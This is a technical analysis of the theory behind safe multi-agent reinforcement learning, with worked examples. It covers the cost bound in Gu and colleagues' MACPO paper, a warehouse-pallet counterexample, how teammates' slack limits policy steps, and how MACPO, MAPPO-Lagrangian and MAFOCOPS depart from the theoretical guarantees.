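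1. Compute the reward and cost advantages of the current joint policy $\boldsymbol\pi_k$ exactly, for every state and action.
2. From the largest advantages, compute the constants $\nu$ (for reward) and $\nu^i$ (for agent $i$'s cost), which convert a change of policy into a worst-case error.
3. Draw a random order and number the agents 1 to $n$ accordingly.
4. Before agent $m$'s turn, compute its step limit $\delta_m$ from the slack that the other agents have left.
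5. Let agent $m$ pick a new policy within that limit that also keeps a worst-case estimate of its own cost within budget. Among these policies it takes the one with the highest surrogate reward, minus a penalty for moving.

The surrogate reward and the penalty in step 5, including the constant $\nu$, are the ones that Kuba and colleagues had used the month before. Gu and colleagues also kept their measure of movement, the largest KL divergence over all states:

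$$D_m=\max_s D_{KL}\big(\pi^m_k(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi^m_{k+1}(\cdot|s)\big).$$

The cost constants $\nu^i$, the step limits in step 4 and the cost condition in step 5 are new, and all depend on one inequality.

### The cost bound

Lemma 4.3 of the paper bounds agent $i$'s cost after the whole team has moved from $\boldsymbol\pi_k$ to $\boldsymbol\pi_{k+1}$:

$$J^i(\boldsymbol\pi_{k+1})\le J^i(\boldsymbol\pi_k)+L_C^i(\pi^i_{k+1})+\nu^i\sum_{h=1}^{n}D_h,\qquad \nu^i=\frac{4\gamma\,\max_{s,a^i}|A_C^i(s,a^i)|}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

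The new cost is at most the old cost, plus the agent's own surrogate, plus $\nu^i$ times the sum of all agents' maximum KL divergences. The surrogate is

$$L_C^i(\pi^i)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\boldsymbol\pi_k},\,a^i\sim\pi^i}\big[A_C^i(s,a^i)\big],$$

where the cost advantage $A_C^i(s,a^i)$ compares one action of agent $i$ with its average behavior and assumes that the teammates act as they do now. Teammates' new policies enter the bound only through the distance they have moved. If the distances are small, Gu and colleagues conclude, each agent can look after its own surrogate cost and ignore what exactly the others are changing.

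The proof applies a single-agent result from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) by treating the team as one agent with a joint action. It compares runs of the old and new joint policies that use the same random numbers. Let $\alpha$ be the largest probability, over all states, that the policies pick different joint actions. The runs are identical until the policies first disagree, provided that the environment responds to the same action in the same way. The surrogate accounts for the first disagreement because it evaluates the new policy's actions in the states that the old policy reaches. It omits only the effects of later disagreements, and the chance of two disagreements shrinks with $\alpha^2$.

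To turn this into a number, take some time step $t$. The probability that the runs have disagreed before $t$ is at most $1-(1-\alpha)^t$. In any state, the average advantage of the new policy's action is at most $2\alpha\max|A|$ in size, because it is zero whenever the two policies agree. The surrogate's error at time $t$ is therefore at most $4\alpha\,(1-(1-\alpha)^t)\max|A|$, and the discounted sum over all time steps is

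$$\frac{4\alpha^2\gamma\,\max|A|}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma(1-\alpha))}\;\le\;\frac{4\gamma\,\max|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2.$$

One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from adding up errors over the whole future, and the other comes from the many chances the two policies have to disagree before any given time step. Two substitutions finish the proof, using the facts that $\alpha^2$ is at most the maximum KL divergence of the joint policy and that, for a product policy, this divergence is at most the sum of the agents' individual maximum divergences.

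### Where the lemma fails

When applied to a team, the 2015 result contains the cost advantage of the joint action, which Gu and colleagues replace with the advantage of agent $i$'s own action. Although an agent's immediate cost in their model depends only on the state and its own action, the advantage also includes future costs, which depend on how teammates' actions affect later states. The following counterexample was derived for this report and does not come from a published source.

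At every time step, robot 2 leaves a pallet in the aisle with probability 0.1. One step later, robot 1 incurs a cost of 1 from the pallet, whatever it does, and the pallet is then removed. With $\gamma=0.9$, robot 1's expected cost is $0.1\times(0.9+0.81+\dots)=0.1\times 9=0.9$. Robot 1's actions don't affect this cost, so its cost advantages are all zero, and so are its surrogate and $\nu^1$. Lemma 4.3 then implies that robot 1's cost cannot rise, whatever robot 2 does, but the cost doubles to 1.8 if robot 2 starts leaving pallets with probability 0.2.

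When the two runs are compared side by side, robot 2 is the first to act differently, and robot 1's surrogate does not account for that difference. If the formula uses the joint action, the surrogate is exact in this case. Leaving a pallet has a cost advantage of 0.81 for robot 1 and not leaving one has −0.09, so the average under the new policy is $0.2\times0.81-0.8\times0.09=0.09$ per step. Multiplying by $1/(1-\gamma)=10$ gives the true increase of 0.9.

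Putting the joint action only into $\nu$ is not enough. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) does this in a version of the lemma for costs that all agents share, but its surrogate still keeps the teammates at their old policies. In the pallet example, $\nu$ would then be 292. If robot 2 moves only from 0.1 to 0.101, the maximum KL divergence is about 0.0000055, so the bound allows a cost increase of 0.0016, while the true increase is 0.009. For small enough moves, the error term is always smaller than the missing part of the surrogate, because the error term shrinks with the square of the change and the missing part shrinks in proportion to it.

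Lemma 4.3 does hold if, under the current policies, a teammate's action doesn't affect agent $i$'s expected future cost. The joint-action advantage then equals the own-action advantage, and the proof is valid. Robots with separate work areas come close to meeting this condition, but two robots that share an aisle do not. Neither do two cars at a junction, the example Gu and colleagues use to motivate the problem.

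### How teammates' slack limits each step

The rest of the paper's argument takes the lemma as given and shares out the room that it leaves. Before agent $m$'s turn, define the worst-case slack of agent $i$ as

$$w^i_m=c^i-J^i(\boldsymbol\pi_k)-L_C^i-\nu^i\sum_{l<m}D_l.$$

This is the slack at the start of the round, minus the agent's own surrogate if it has already moved (if not, the surrogate is zero), minus an allowance for everyone who has moved so far. Remark B.1 of the paper then sets agent $m$'s step limit at

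$$\delta_m=\min_{i\neq m}\frac{w^i_m}{\nu^i}.$$

The teammate with the least room, relative to how sensitive its cost is, decides how far agent $m$ may go. Agent $m$ must also protect its own budget:

$$J^m(\boldsymbol\pi_k)+L_C^m(\pi^m)+\nu^m\Big(D_m+\sum_{l<m}D_l\Big)\le c^m.$$

In the printed Algorithm 1, each earlier agent's term in this condition uses that agent's own $\nu$, but the proof and the formula above use the updating agent's $\nu^m$ throughout. The printed version must be a mistake, because the condition concerns agent $m$'s cost, and only agent $m$'s cost advantages determine how much that cost can rise. If $\nu^1=36$ and $\nu^2=360$, the printed version would make the first agent's term in the second agent's condition a tenth of the correct size.

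In this example, three robots have slacks of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and $\nu=360$ for each. The table shows one round. Each robot's step limit comes from the slack of the other two.

| Turn | Step limit | Step taken | Own surrogate cost | Slack left: robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| Robot 1 | 0.00111 | 0.0005 | +0.20 | 0.420 | 0.420 | 0.220 |
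| Robot 2 | 0.00061 | 0.0004 | −0.10 | 0.276 | 0.376 | 0.076 |
| Robot 3 | 0.00077 | 0.0001 | +0.03 | 0.240 | 0.340 | 0.010 |

Robot 1's step of 0.0005 takes $360\times0.0005=0.18$ from every robot's slack, including its own, and its extra surrogate cost takes another 0.20 from its own slack. Robot 2 lowers its surrogate cost and regains 0.10. On robot 3's turn, its teammates' slack would allow a step of 0.00077, but its own constraint limits it to a much smaller one. The last row is a worst case, and the slack is usually larger once the program computes the new policy's true costs at the start of the next round.

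Two consequences follow from the formula for $\delta_m$. Both are derived here; Gu and colleagues do not draw them.

**If another agent has no slack, the first agent to update cannot change its policy.** Its step limit is zero, and a maximum KL divergence of zero means the same action probabilities in every state. The limit rules out even changes that would lower the other agent's cost, because the formula depends only on the distance between the old and new policies. The agent without slack can free the team if the random order puts it first and it finds a policy with a lower surrogate cost. But if two agents have no slack, each blocks the other and everyone else. No policy changes in that round or any later one, since each round starts from the same policy. Theorem 4.4 still holds, because an unchanged policy neither loses reward nor breaks a budget. This is awkward where reward and cost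 conflict, because the best policies there tend to use up the budgets, and the permitted steps shrink as the team gets closer to them.

**The guarantee applies only if the current policy is within budget.** Suppose robot 3 is over budget and robot 1 updates first. Robot 1's step limit is then negative, and since KL divergence is never negative, no policy qualifies, not even the old one. If robot 3 updates first and the others are below budget, it may find a policy that brings its cost back within budget, but the reward may fall because its old policy is not among the permitted ones.

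The second point conflicts with a comment in Algorithm 1, where Gu and colleagues allow an unsafe initial policy and refer to their experiments. The practical methods in those experiments did start over budget and bring their costs down, but MACPO has a recovery step for this purpose, and Algorithm 1 does not. Remark B.1 requires the current policy to meet the budgets, as Achiam and colleagues had required for a single agent. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) also requires a feasible current policy in its account of the team's guarantee.

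### How small the steps are

With $\gamma=0.99$ and a largest cost advantage of 1, $\nu$ is 39,600, the same as for reward. A slack of 1 then allows the whole team a KL divergence of $1/39{,}600\approx0.000025$, assuming no agent's surrogate cost rises. With $\gamma=0.9$, later costs count for much less, so $\nu$ falls to 360 and the allowance is about 110 times larger. The last row of the table shows the longest step a robot can take if it currently enters a crossing with probability 0.5 and uses the entire allowance alone.

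| | $\gamma=0.99$ | $\gamma=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\nu$ | 39,600 | 360 |
| KL divergence allowed for the team | 0.000025 | 0.0028 |
| New probability of entering | 0.504 | 0.537 |

In their experiments, Gu and colleagues used $\gamma=0.99$ and let each agent's *average* KL divergence reach 0.0065 on simulated walking robots and 0.001 on simulated robot arms. These limits are about 260 and 40 times the allowance for a slack of 1. Each agent gets the full limit, so six agents controlling a walking robot could together use 0.039, about 1,500 times the allowance. A slack of 1 is also generous for some of these tasks. Costs are never negative, so slack cannot exceed the budget, which was 0.2, 1 or 5 depending on the walking robot.

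The largest advantage may also be well above 1. The "ant" robots in these tests incur a cost of 1 whenever they are too close to a wall or have toppled. If one bad action topples a robot and it stays down, that action can have a cost advantage of nearly 100, which reduces the allowance by the same factor.

Some of the gap comes from loose bounds in the proof. Gu and colleagues use the inequality $\alpha^2\le D_{KL}$, but Pinsker's inequality, which Achiam and colleagues use, gives $\alpha^2\le D_{KL}/2$ and so halves $\nu$. Keeping the tighter of the two expressions for the surrogate's error, which has $1-\gamma(1-\alpha)$ in the denominator, narrows the gap a little further. With both changes, the allowance for a slack of 1 rises to about 0.00008, which is still 80 times below the limit for a single walking robot's agent.

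Schulman and colleagues had already noted that the theoretical penalty would make steps very small, and they replaced it with a trust region. They also limited the average KL divergence across states instead of the maximum, because the maximum puts a separate constraint on every state. The two performed about equally well in their tests, but those tests measured reward, and an average can hide a large change in a state that the agents rarely visit. If a robot spends a tenth of its time at crossings and its policy changes nowhere else, an average divergence of 0.0065 allows the probability of an action at a crossing to rise from 0.5 to about 0.67.

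MACPO relaxes the procedure in these and other ways, so it operates far outside the range where the lemma could certify a step. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) likewise attributes the bounds to the theoretical sequential procedure under its assumptions, not to updates of neural-network policies.

### The theorem

The proof of Theorem 4.4 uses these step limits and starts from a feasible joint policy. Every agent's slack is then at least zero, so the first agent's step limit is too. The first agent satisfies that limit and its own budget condition, which keeps every worst-case slack at zero or above. The same holds for each later agent in turn. After the last agent's turn, each agent's worst-case slack equals its budget minus the right-hand side of Lemma 4.3. If the lemma holds, all true costs are within budget, so the new joint policy is feasible and the next round can start from it.

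The reward argument of Kuba and colleagues still holds as long as every agent is allowed to keep its old policy. If the starting policy is feasible, the cost constraints always allow this, because a step of length zero with no change in surrogate cost satisfies every condition. The feasible start therefore supports both the reward and cost guarantees.

When the lemma fails in the pallet example, the theorem fails too (again derived here). Suppose that every pallet robot 2 leaves in the aisle saves it a trip and earns the team a reward of 1, and that robot 1's budget is 1. Robot 1's current cost is 0.9, so the start is feasible. Because $\nu^1$ is zero, robot 1's budget doesn't limit robot 2's step, and only the penalty for moving does. (Charging robot 1 a tiny cost for one of its own actions would make $\nu^1$ positive and avoid the division by zero, with the same outcome.) Following Algorithm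 1 exactly, robot 2 raises its probability of leaving a pallet from 0.1 to about 0.103, 0.106, 0.109 and 0.112 in four rounds. The team's expected reward rises each round, from 1 to 1.12. Robot 1's cost reaches 0.98 in the third round and 1.007 in the fourth, which is over budget. Every advantage in this calculation is exact, so neither sampling nor neural networks cause the violation.

### What taking turns contributes

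The reward guarantee depends on agents updating their policies in turn, as in the theory behind HATRPO. Updating in turn also lets later agents use whatever KL allowance earlier ones left over. The cost bound in Lemma 4.3 requires only a cap on how far each agent's policy moves, which a team could agree on in advance without taking turns.

The same three robots, with slacks of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, might reserve a total KL divergence of 0.0006 for the round, 0.0002 each. With $\nu=360$, this sets aside 0.216 units of every robot's slack. Robot 1 may then raise its surrogate cost by up to 0.584, robot 2 by 0.384 and robot 3 by 0.184. All three can update at the same time without knowing the others' choices, and they all stay within budget where Lemma 4.3 holds. However, a robot with little to gain may leave part of its share unused.

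Hepeng Li and Haibo He had already used fixed shares for reward in *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2020). They gave each of $N$ agents a KL limit of $\delta/N$, which keeps the joint policy within $\delta$ because the divergences add up. In *Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity*, Sun, Devlin and colleagues (2022) divided a limit on the total shift in action probabilities in the same way and proved a bound on reward, but did not treat costs, for agents that update simultaneously. In their StarCraft II experiments, when each agent's clipping range was fixed at 0.1, the team's total shift increased almost in proportion to the number of agents. The MACPO experiments used the same KL limit of 0.0065 per agent whether two, three or six agents controlled the walking robot, so the limit on the team's total policy change was three times as large for six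 agents as for two.

Equal shares are simple but may waste part of the allowance. Sun and colleagues suspected this after limiting the joint change worked better in their tests than limiting each agent separately. *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation* (2025) describes two ways of dividing a single KL allowance unevenly. One gives more to the agents with the highest individual advantages, the other to groups of agents whose advantages are consistently high. Both learned better joint policies than HATRPO, which uses uniform limits. Algorithm 1 instead divides its allowance by the order in which agents update. The first agent can use everything its teammates' slack permits, whether or not it has the most to gain, and only the random order evens this out over many rounds.

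A cap can also protect budgets in cases like the pallet example, where Lemma 4.3 fails. The following bound is derived here from the same ingredients. In any state, the new joint policy's average cost advantage is at most $2\alpha$ times the largest joint-action advantage, and the discounted time steps add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Hence

$$J^i(\boldsymbol\pi_{k+1})-J^i(\boldsymbol\pi_k)\le\frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s,\mathbf a}|A_C^i(s,\mathbf a)|,$$

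where $\alpha$ is at most the sum of the agents' own largest shifts in action probabilities. With $\gamma=0.99$, a largest advantage of 1 and a slack of 1, the shifts may total 0.005, so two agents could take 0.0025 each. At this slack the cap is about as strict as the error term in Lemma 4.3, since $39{,}600\times0.005^2\approx1$. With less slack it is stricter. The agents can still take turns to update for reward within their shares, and because keeping the old policy always satisfies the cap, both halves of Theorem 4.4 then hold from a feasible start.

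A finer repair would apply the advantage decomposition to costs as well, so that updating in turn would matter for them too. Each agent, in its turn, would estimate how much its own change adds to every teammate's cost, given the changes already made, and would keep all of those bounds within budget. It could then take longer steps that lower the others' costs, whereas the cap above limits those steps as much as any others. But each turn would involve a constraint for every agent's cost instead of one, and the cost critics would need the joint action as input.

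### The assumptions, line by line

The proof uses each of its assumptions at an identifiable point. Some of them can fail without bringing down the whole theorem.

| Assumption | Where the proof uses it | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact advantages | In both surrogates, and in $\nu$, which needs the largest advantage over all states and actions | An underestimated cost or $\nu$ permits steps that are too long |
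| Every policy sees the full state | The agents draw their actions independently given $s$, so their KL divergences add up | The proof still covers an agent that reads a fixed part of the state, but not one that remembers past observations, unless $s$ includes its memory |
| KL divergence is a maximum over all states | The chance of disagreement is at most $\alpha$ wherever the runs lead | An average can hide a large change in a rarely visited state |
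| Feasible start | The first step limit is at least zero, and the old policy is among the permitted ones | There may be no permitted policy, and the reward may fall |
| Fixed environment dynamics | Two runs with the same actions and random numbers reach the same states | Data from the old policy no longer describe the environment that the new one will face |
| Shared reward | The agents' contributions add up to the joint advantage | The reward guarantee fails; the cost bound does not use this assumption |
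| Costs depend on the agent's own action | The own-action cost advantage replaces the joint-action one | The cost bound fails; it also fails if teammates affect the agent's later costs |
| Every learner obeys the scheme | The bound adds up the movement of all $n$ agents | An agent outside the scheme uses up slack that nobody has set aside |

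## 2021 to 2023: MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian as they are actually run

Algorithm 1 requires the exact advantage of every action in every state, which cannot be computed for a robot whose joints move through a continuous range of angles. Gu and colleagues therefore ran their experiments with two approximations. MACPO solves a simplified constrained problem at each agent's turn, much as CPO does for a single agent. MAPPO-Lagrangian penalizes cost using a Lagrange multiplier and follows the gradient. In both methods, each agent has its own small neural network (one hidden layer of 64 units in the 2021 experiments), the agents update in random order, and the running weight $M$ accounts for the changes made by agents earlier in that order.

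### One round of MACPO

The team first runs its current policies to collect data. On the simulated walking robots, a batch held 16,000 time steps, or 16 episodes of 1,000 steps, and every quantity the theorem assumes is known has to be estimated from them. When the budget is small, 16 episodes can be too few for a reliable estimate. For example, if an ant robot incurs a total cost of 10 in 2% of its episodes and none in the rest, its average cost is 0.2, exactly the budget that Gu and colleagues set for the ant tasks. In 72% of batches, no costly episode occurs and the sample average is zero. In the other 28%, the sample average is at least 0.625, more than three times the budget.

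Next come the advantages. One critic network estimates the team's expected future reward $V(s)$, and each agent has a further critic for each of its costs. A standard technique called generalized advantage estimation (GAE) compares what happened with what the critic predicted:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\kappa)^l\,\big[r_{t+l}+\gamma V(s_{t+l+1})-V(s_{t+l})\big].$$

The bracket is positive when a step turned out better than predicted. The setting $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, controls how much later steps count. The cost advantage uses the cost and its critic in place of $r$ and $V$.

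These cost estimates contain more information than MACPO uses. In the pallet example, an accurate critic predicts a cost of 0.9 for robot 1 when the aisle is clear and 1.9 when a pallet blocks it. Each time robot 2 leaves a pallet, robot 1's estimated cost advantage (with $\kappa=0$) is $0.9\times1.9-0.9=0.81$, whatever robot 1 did. The estimates therefore capture robot 2's effect on robot 1, even though the critic's input is only the state, not the joint action. But robot 2's update uses only robot 2's costs, and robot 1's update treats the effect as noise that averages out. MACPO also reweights the reward estimates to account for earlier agents' changes, but not the cost estimates.

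At its turn, an agent solves CPO's update problem for its own budget, with a fixed limit $\delta$ on its average KL divergence. Unlike in Algorithm 1, the cost condition leaves no margin for the surrogate's error, and the step limit doesn't depend on the teammates' slack. The second change means that an agent without slack can no longer prevent the whole team from updating, but also that nothing in an agent's update protects its teammates' budgets.

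For neural networks MACPO also takes over CPO's linear and quadratic approximations. If $x$ is the change in the agent's parameters, and the agent has one cost, the problem becomes

$$\max_x\ g^{T}x\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad (J_C-c)+b^{T}x\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\,x^{T}Hx\le\delta.$$

Here $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of the surrogate reward and surrogate cost, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average KL divergence. A network with 30 inputs, 64 hidden units and 4 outputs has 2,244 parameters, so $H$ has about five million entries. MACPO avoids inverting $H$ by using the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of $H$ with vectors.

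A policy with two parameters illustrates the solution. Raising either parameter by 1 would raise the reward by 1. Raising the first by 1 would also raise the cost by 1, but the second does not affect the cost. $H$ is the identity matrix and $\delta=0.02$, so a step can be at most 0.2 long.

| Slack | Step | Predicted change in reward | Predicted change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.141, 0.141) | +0.283 | +0.141 |
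| 0.1 | (0.100, 0.173) | +0.273 | +0.100 |
| −0.1 | (−0.100, 0.173) | +0.073 | −0.100 |
| −0.3 | (−0.200, 0) | −0.200 | −0.200 |

With ample slack, the agent ignores the cost. With a slack of 0.1, it shifts its update toward the parameter that adds no cost. When it is 0.1 over budget, it can still get back within budget and gain reward in the same step. When it is 0.3 over budget, no permitted step is long enough to get back within budget, so the agent takes the recovery step in the last row, which leaves it 0.1 over.

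MACPO then shrinks the proposed step, as CPO does, until the new policy meets the limits on the batch and improves the surrogate reward. Gu and colleagues list a fraction of 0.5 in their settings, which would halve the step each time. This search catches errors in the linear approximation but not errors in the batch, because it uses the same 16 episodes that produced the step.

The recovery step has two weaknesses. Gu and colleagues give it only for agents with a single cost, although the theorem allows several. The trust region also fixes the step's length, however small the gradient $b$ is. If robot 1 in the pallet example goes over budget, its true cost gradient is zero because its actions don't affect that cost, but noise will make the estimated gradient nonzero. Robot 1 may then take a full-length step in a random direction, with no regard for reward, while robot 2 stays within its budget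 and keeps leaving pallets.

The next table sets the conditions of Algorithm 1 against their replacements.

| Algorithm 1 | MACPO | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exact reward and cost advantages | Estimates from critics and one batch | A lucky batch can hide a cost |
| Largest KL divergence over all states | Average over the sampled states | A large change in a rarely visited state can pass |
| Step limits based on teammates' slack | The same $\delta$ for every agent | No update protects a teammate's budget |
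| Allowance for the surrogate's error | No allowance | A step that uses all the slack on paper may exceed the budget |
| True surrogates and KL divergence | First-order reward and cost, second-order KL | Errors grow with the step; the backward search catches some |
| Policies that read the full state | Networks that read the agent's own observations | Fewer policies to choose from |
| Feasible start | Any start, with a recovery step | Reward may fall during recovery |

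Using local observations weakens the guarantees least, because the networks in the 2021 experiments had no memory and the proof still covers such agents. Omitting the allowance and the step limits matters most, because the proof of the cost guarantee consists almost entirely of them.

### MAPPO-Lagrangian

MAPPO-Lagrangian begins a round in the same way, with a batch, the same estimates and a random order. At its turn, an agent with one cost combines the two kinds of advantage into one,

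$$M^{(\lambda)}=M-\lambda\,\hat A_C,$$

where $\lambda$ is the current price. It then improves its policy with PPO's clipped objective, using $M^{(\lambda)}$ as the advantage. The method needs no matrix $H$, no backward search and no recovery step. If the agent is over budget, the only remedy is a higher price.

After each gradient step on the policy, the price changes too:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\Big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\big[(1-\gamma)(\hat J_C-c)+\mathrm{mean}(\rho\,\hat A_C)\big]\Big).$$

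The first term in the brackets is the excess over the budget per time step. The second estimates how much the agent's changes so far in this turn will add to its cost per step, where $\rho$ is again the ratio of new to old action probabilities. The Lagrange multiplier can thus respond to a risky update before the team has tried it.

Clipping replaces the limit on KL divergence, and it restrains policy changes whether they raise or lower the cost. Suppose the Lagrange multiplier is high enough to make entering a crossing unattractive for the warehouse robot, which currently enters with probability 0.9. With a clipping range of 0.2, the objective stops rewarding further reductions once that probability reaches 0.72. The robot may therefore take several rounds to become cautious enough, even with the right multiplier.

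Gu and colleagues justify MAPPO-Lagrangian by noting that an infinite Lagrange multiplier rules out any policy that violates a constraint. In their argument, the policy is chosen first and the multiplier second. In the problem they then set out to solve, the multiplier is chosen first and the policy second. The two problems have the same answer only under certain conditions, which may not hold for a team of agents.

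### Pseudocode, settings and the starting price

The program cannot be running the MAPPO-Lagrangian pseudocode exactly as printed. The pseudocode sets the Lagrange multiplier to zero at the start of each agent's turn and computes the combined advantage once, before the loop that updates the policy and the multiplier. If the program followed this literally, the agent would optimize reward alone and the multiplier would have no effect. The program presumably recomputes the combined advantage whenever the multiplier changes. The pseudocode also sums the last term of the multiplier update over the whole episode, although the scaling of the first term implies that it should be averaged. In a 1,000-step episode, this makes the last term 1,000 times too large.

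The estimate $\hat J_C$ also doesn't match the quantity that the budget limits. The budget applies to the discounted cost from the start of an episode, but the pseudocode averages the cost critic's predictions over all the states in the batch. If a robot incurs no cost for 500 steps and then a cost of 1 at each of the next 500, its discounted cost from the start is only 0.65 at $\gamma=0.99$, while the average over visited states is about 50. In this example, the pseudocode is stricter than the formal constraint and arguably closer to what a designer would want.

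The published settings suggest that the Lagrange multiplier does not start at zero either. Gu and colleagues list a "Lagrangian coefficient" of 0.78, with a learning rate of 0.001. Zhao, Yang and colleagues ran new experiments with the released code for *Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2023), and list what appears to be the same setting as lambda. They found that MAPPO-Lagrangian's performance depended heavily on this setting, so they tuned it separately for each category of task. Their values were between 0.38 and 0.59 for walking robots, and 0.14 and 0.68 for two tasks with robot hands.

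This sensitivity makes sense because the Lagrange multiplier changes so slowly. Gu and colleagues describe five inner steps per turn, but their settings list five passes through the data and 40 minibatches, which in ordinary PPO means 200 gradient steps. Even then, an excess of 10 units raises the multiplier by only about $200\times0.001\times0.01\times10=0.02$, if the last term stays near zero. A multiplier of 0.78 becomes 0.80, and one that starts at zero becomes 0.02. With five steps, the increase is 0.0005. For the hand tasks, Zhao and colleagues used learning rates of 0.0000001 and 0.0000009, so low that the multiplier probably stayed nearly constant throughout training.

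The warehouse robot keeps entering crossings until the Lagrange multiplier exceeds 2. With a cost of 32.8 and a budget of 25, a multiplier that starts at 0.78 would take about 78 rounds of 200 steps to reach 2. It never reaches 2 if the program resets it each round. As run, MAPPO-Lagrangian is therefore close to the fixed-multiplier method it was supposed to replace, and the user has to guess a good value in advance.

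The name MAPPO-Lagrangian also covers different implementations. *SafeDiSTL*, which used it as a baseline in October 2026, reset the multipliers at each agent's turn, as the pseudocode does. A version that resets them to zero could behave quite differently on the same task from one that starts from a tuned value, so results from one are weak evidence about the other.

### Which method the guarantee covers

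According to the abstract of the 2021 paper, both MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian guarantee that every iteration improves reward and satisfies the budgets. But Theorem 4.4 covers only policies produced by Algorithm 1. The paper does not extend the theorem to either practical method, and the replacements listed above remove conditions that the proof needs.

Later in the same paper, Gu and colleagues describe the methods more modestly, calling MACPO's constraints "hard" and MAPPO-Lagrangian's awareness of safety "soft". "Hard" here means that the budget is part of the problem MACPO solves, and that the backward search rejects a step that fails the budget on the sampled data. The true cost can still exceed the budget. They concede that MAPPO-Lagrangian's five inner steps can be too few to solve the constrained problem early in training, and they suggest taking more. More steps might bring the policy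 closer to solving the surrogate problem, but even an exact solution can have a true cost above the budget.

The abstract of the journal version, *Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-robot control* (Gu, Grudzien Kuba and colleagues, 2023), is worded more carefully. It attributes the guarantee to the theoretical algorithm and presents the two practical methods as approximations to it. One of the highlights printed with the abstract still states that MACPO ensures both properties, but it does not claim this for MAPPO-Lagrangian.

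Zhao and colleagues later wrote that it "remains unknown" whether MAPPO-Lagrangian satisfies any worst-case guarantee on cost. An appendix to *SafeDiSTL* goes further, stating that a first-order version of this kind inherits neither CPO's bounds nor those of the theoretical sequential procedure. It also states that practical MACPO updates do not guarantee that every run satisfies the constraints, because of sampling error, local approximations and the finite line search. This is true but too generous to MACPO. Even Algorithm 1's guarantee covers only the average cost, not individual runs, and practical MACPO does not guarantee the average either.

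### MAFOCOPS: computing the target policy first

MACPO's approximations come largely from working with network parameters. Zhao and colleagues proposed a successor, Multi-Agent First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (MAFOCOPS), that starts from the action probabilities instead. For one agent at its turn, with its teammates' policies fixed, the surrogate reward and surrogate cost are linear in those probabilities and the KL limit is convex. The problem therefore has a solution that can be written down without linearizing anything:

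$$\pi^{*}(a|s)=\frac{\pi_k(a|s)}{Z(s)}\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta(s,a)-\nu A_C(s,a)}{\tau}\Big).$$

Here $\eta$ is the agent's reward advantage given its predecessors' new policies, $\nu$ is the weight on cost, and $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This $\nu$ is unrelated to the error constant in the theorem. The temperature $\tau$, which Zhao and colleagues call $\lambda$, controls how far the target moves from the old policy.

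For a warehouse robot that enters a crossing with probability 0.5, and with $\tau=2.2$ as in most of the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the formula gives these targets:

| Price on cost | Target probability of entering |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 |
| 1.3 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.29 |

A neural network may not be able to represent the target exactly, so a second stage trains the network to minimize the KL divergence between the two. The gradient for this stage is an ordinary policy gradient on the combined advantage plus a term that pulls the policy back toward the old one. The program ignores sampled states where the policy has already moved too far, and ends the agent's update when the average divergence passes $\delta$. It needs no second derivatives, backward search or recovery step.

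In theory, each update should recompute $\tau$ and $\nu$ so that the target meets both the KL limit and the budget. That requires $Z(s)$, which takes a lot of computation when there are many possible actions. Zhao and colleagues instead chose a constant $\tau$ by trial and error and adjusted $\nu$ once per turn with the usual Lagrange multiplier update. In practice, MAFOCOPS is therefore a Lagrangian method, although Zhao and colleagues group it with MACPO as a method with hard constraints. It differs from MAPPO-Lagrangian mainly in pulling the policy back toward its old version instead of clipping.

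They also capped the Lagrange multiplier, at 1.3 for the walking robots. With that multiplier, the warehouse robot's target is still above 0.5, so the robot would enter more often no matter how far over budget it was. The advantages in their tasks are on a different scale, but in any task a cap that is too low makes the budget unenforceable. The multiplier also changed slowly, at a learning rate of 0.00005. Training lasted ten million steps, which is 625 rounds if each batch held 16,000 steps as in the original settings. Over that many rounds, a constant excess of 10 units would have raised the multiplier by only 0.31.

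In the tests on walking robots, MAFOCOPS met its cost budgets and earned the best reward overall among the methods with budgets. Its results on four tasks did not depend strongly on the cap on its Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily it penalizes cost. With a cap of 1.3, it earned on average 84.5% of the reward of HAPPO, which has no budget, at 9.9% of HAPPO's cost. Without a cap, it earned 79.2% of the reward at 12.6% of the cost. Removing the cap allows a heavier penalty, which should not raise the cost, so the difference may be mostly noise.

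#### What its bound covers

Zhao and colleagues also derived a worst-case bound. If every agent $l$ moves to its target policy and its KL divergence is at most $\delta^l$ in every state, then

$$J^i(\boldsymbol\pi^*)\le c^i+\frac{2\gamma\max_{s,a^i}|A_C^i(s,a^i)|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sum_{l=1}^{n}\delta^l.$$

This allows a limited overrun, whereas Algorithm 1 allows none. Pinsker's inequality makes the constant half as large as the one in MACPO's theory. The same bound would apply to MACPO's update if the program could solve the constrained problem without linearizing it, because both methods start from that problem.

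Suppose six agents each have a divergence of 0.0125, the limit for the walking robots, with $\gamma=0.99$ and a largest cost advantage of 1. The bound then lets the cost exceed its budget of 25 by $19{,}800\times0.075=1{,}485$. If a step costs at most 1, the discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so this bound, like CPO's, excludes nothing. Even 1,485 is too low, because the program limits the average divergence and the bound uses the maximum. Applying the 2017 bound of Achiam and colleagues to the whole team would avoid that mismatch, since average divergences add up across agents, but it would allow an excess of $\sqrt{2n\delta}\,\gamma\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)^2$, or about 3,800 for $\epsilon_C=1$.

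The proof repeats the step that fails in Lemma 4.3, so the pallet example is a counterexample to this bound too. The bound applies to the target policies, not to the networks trained to imitate them.

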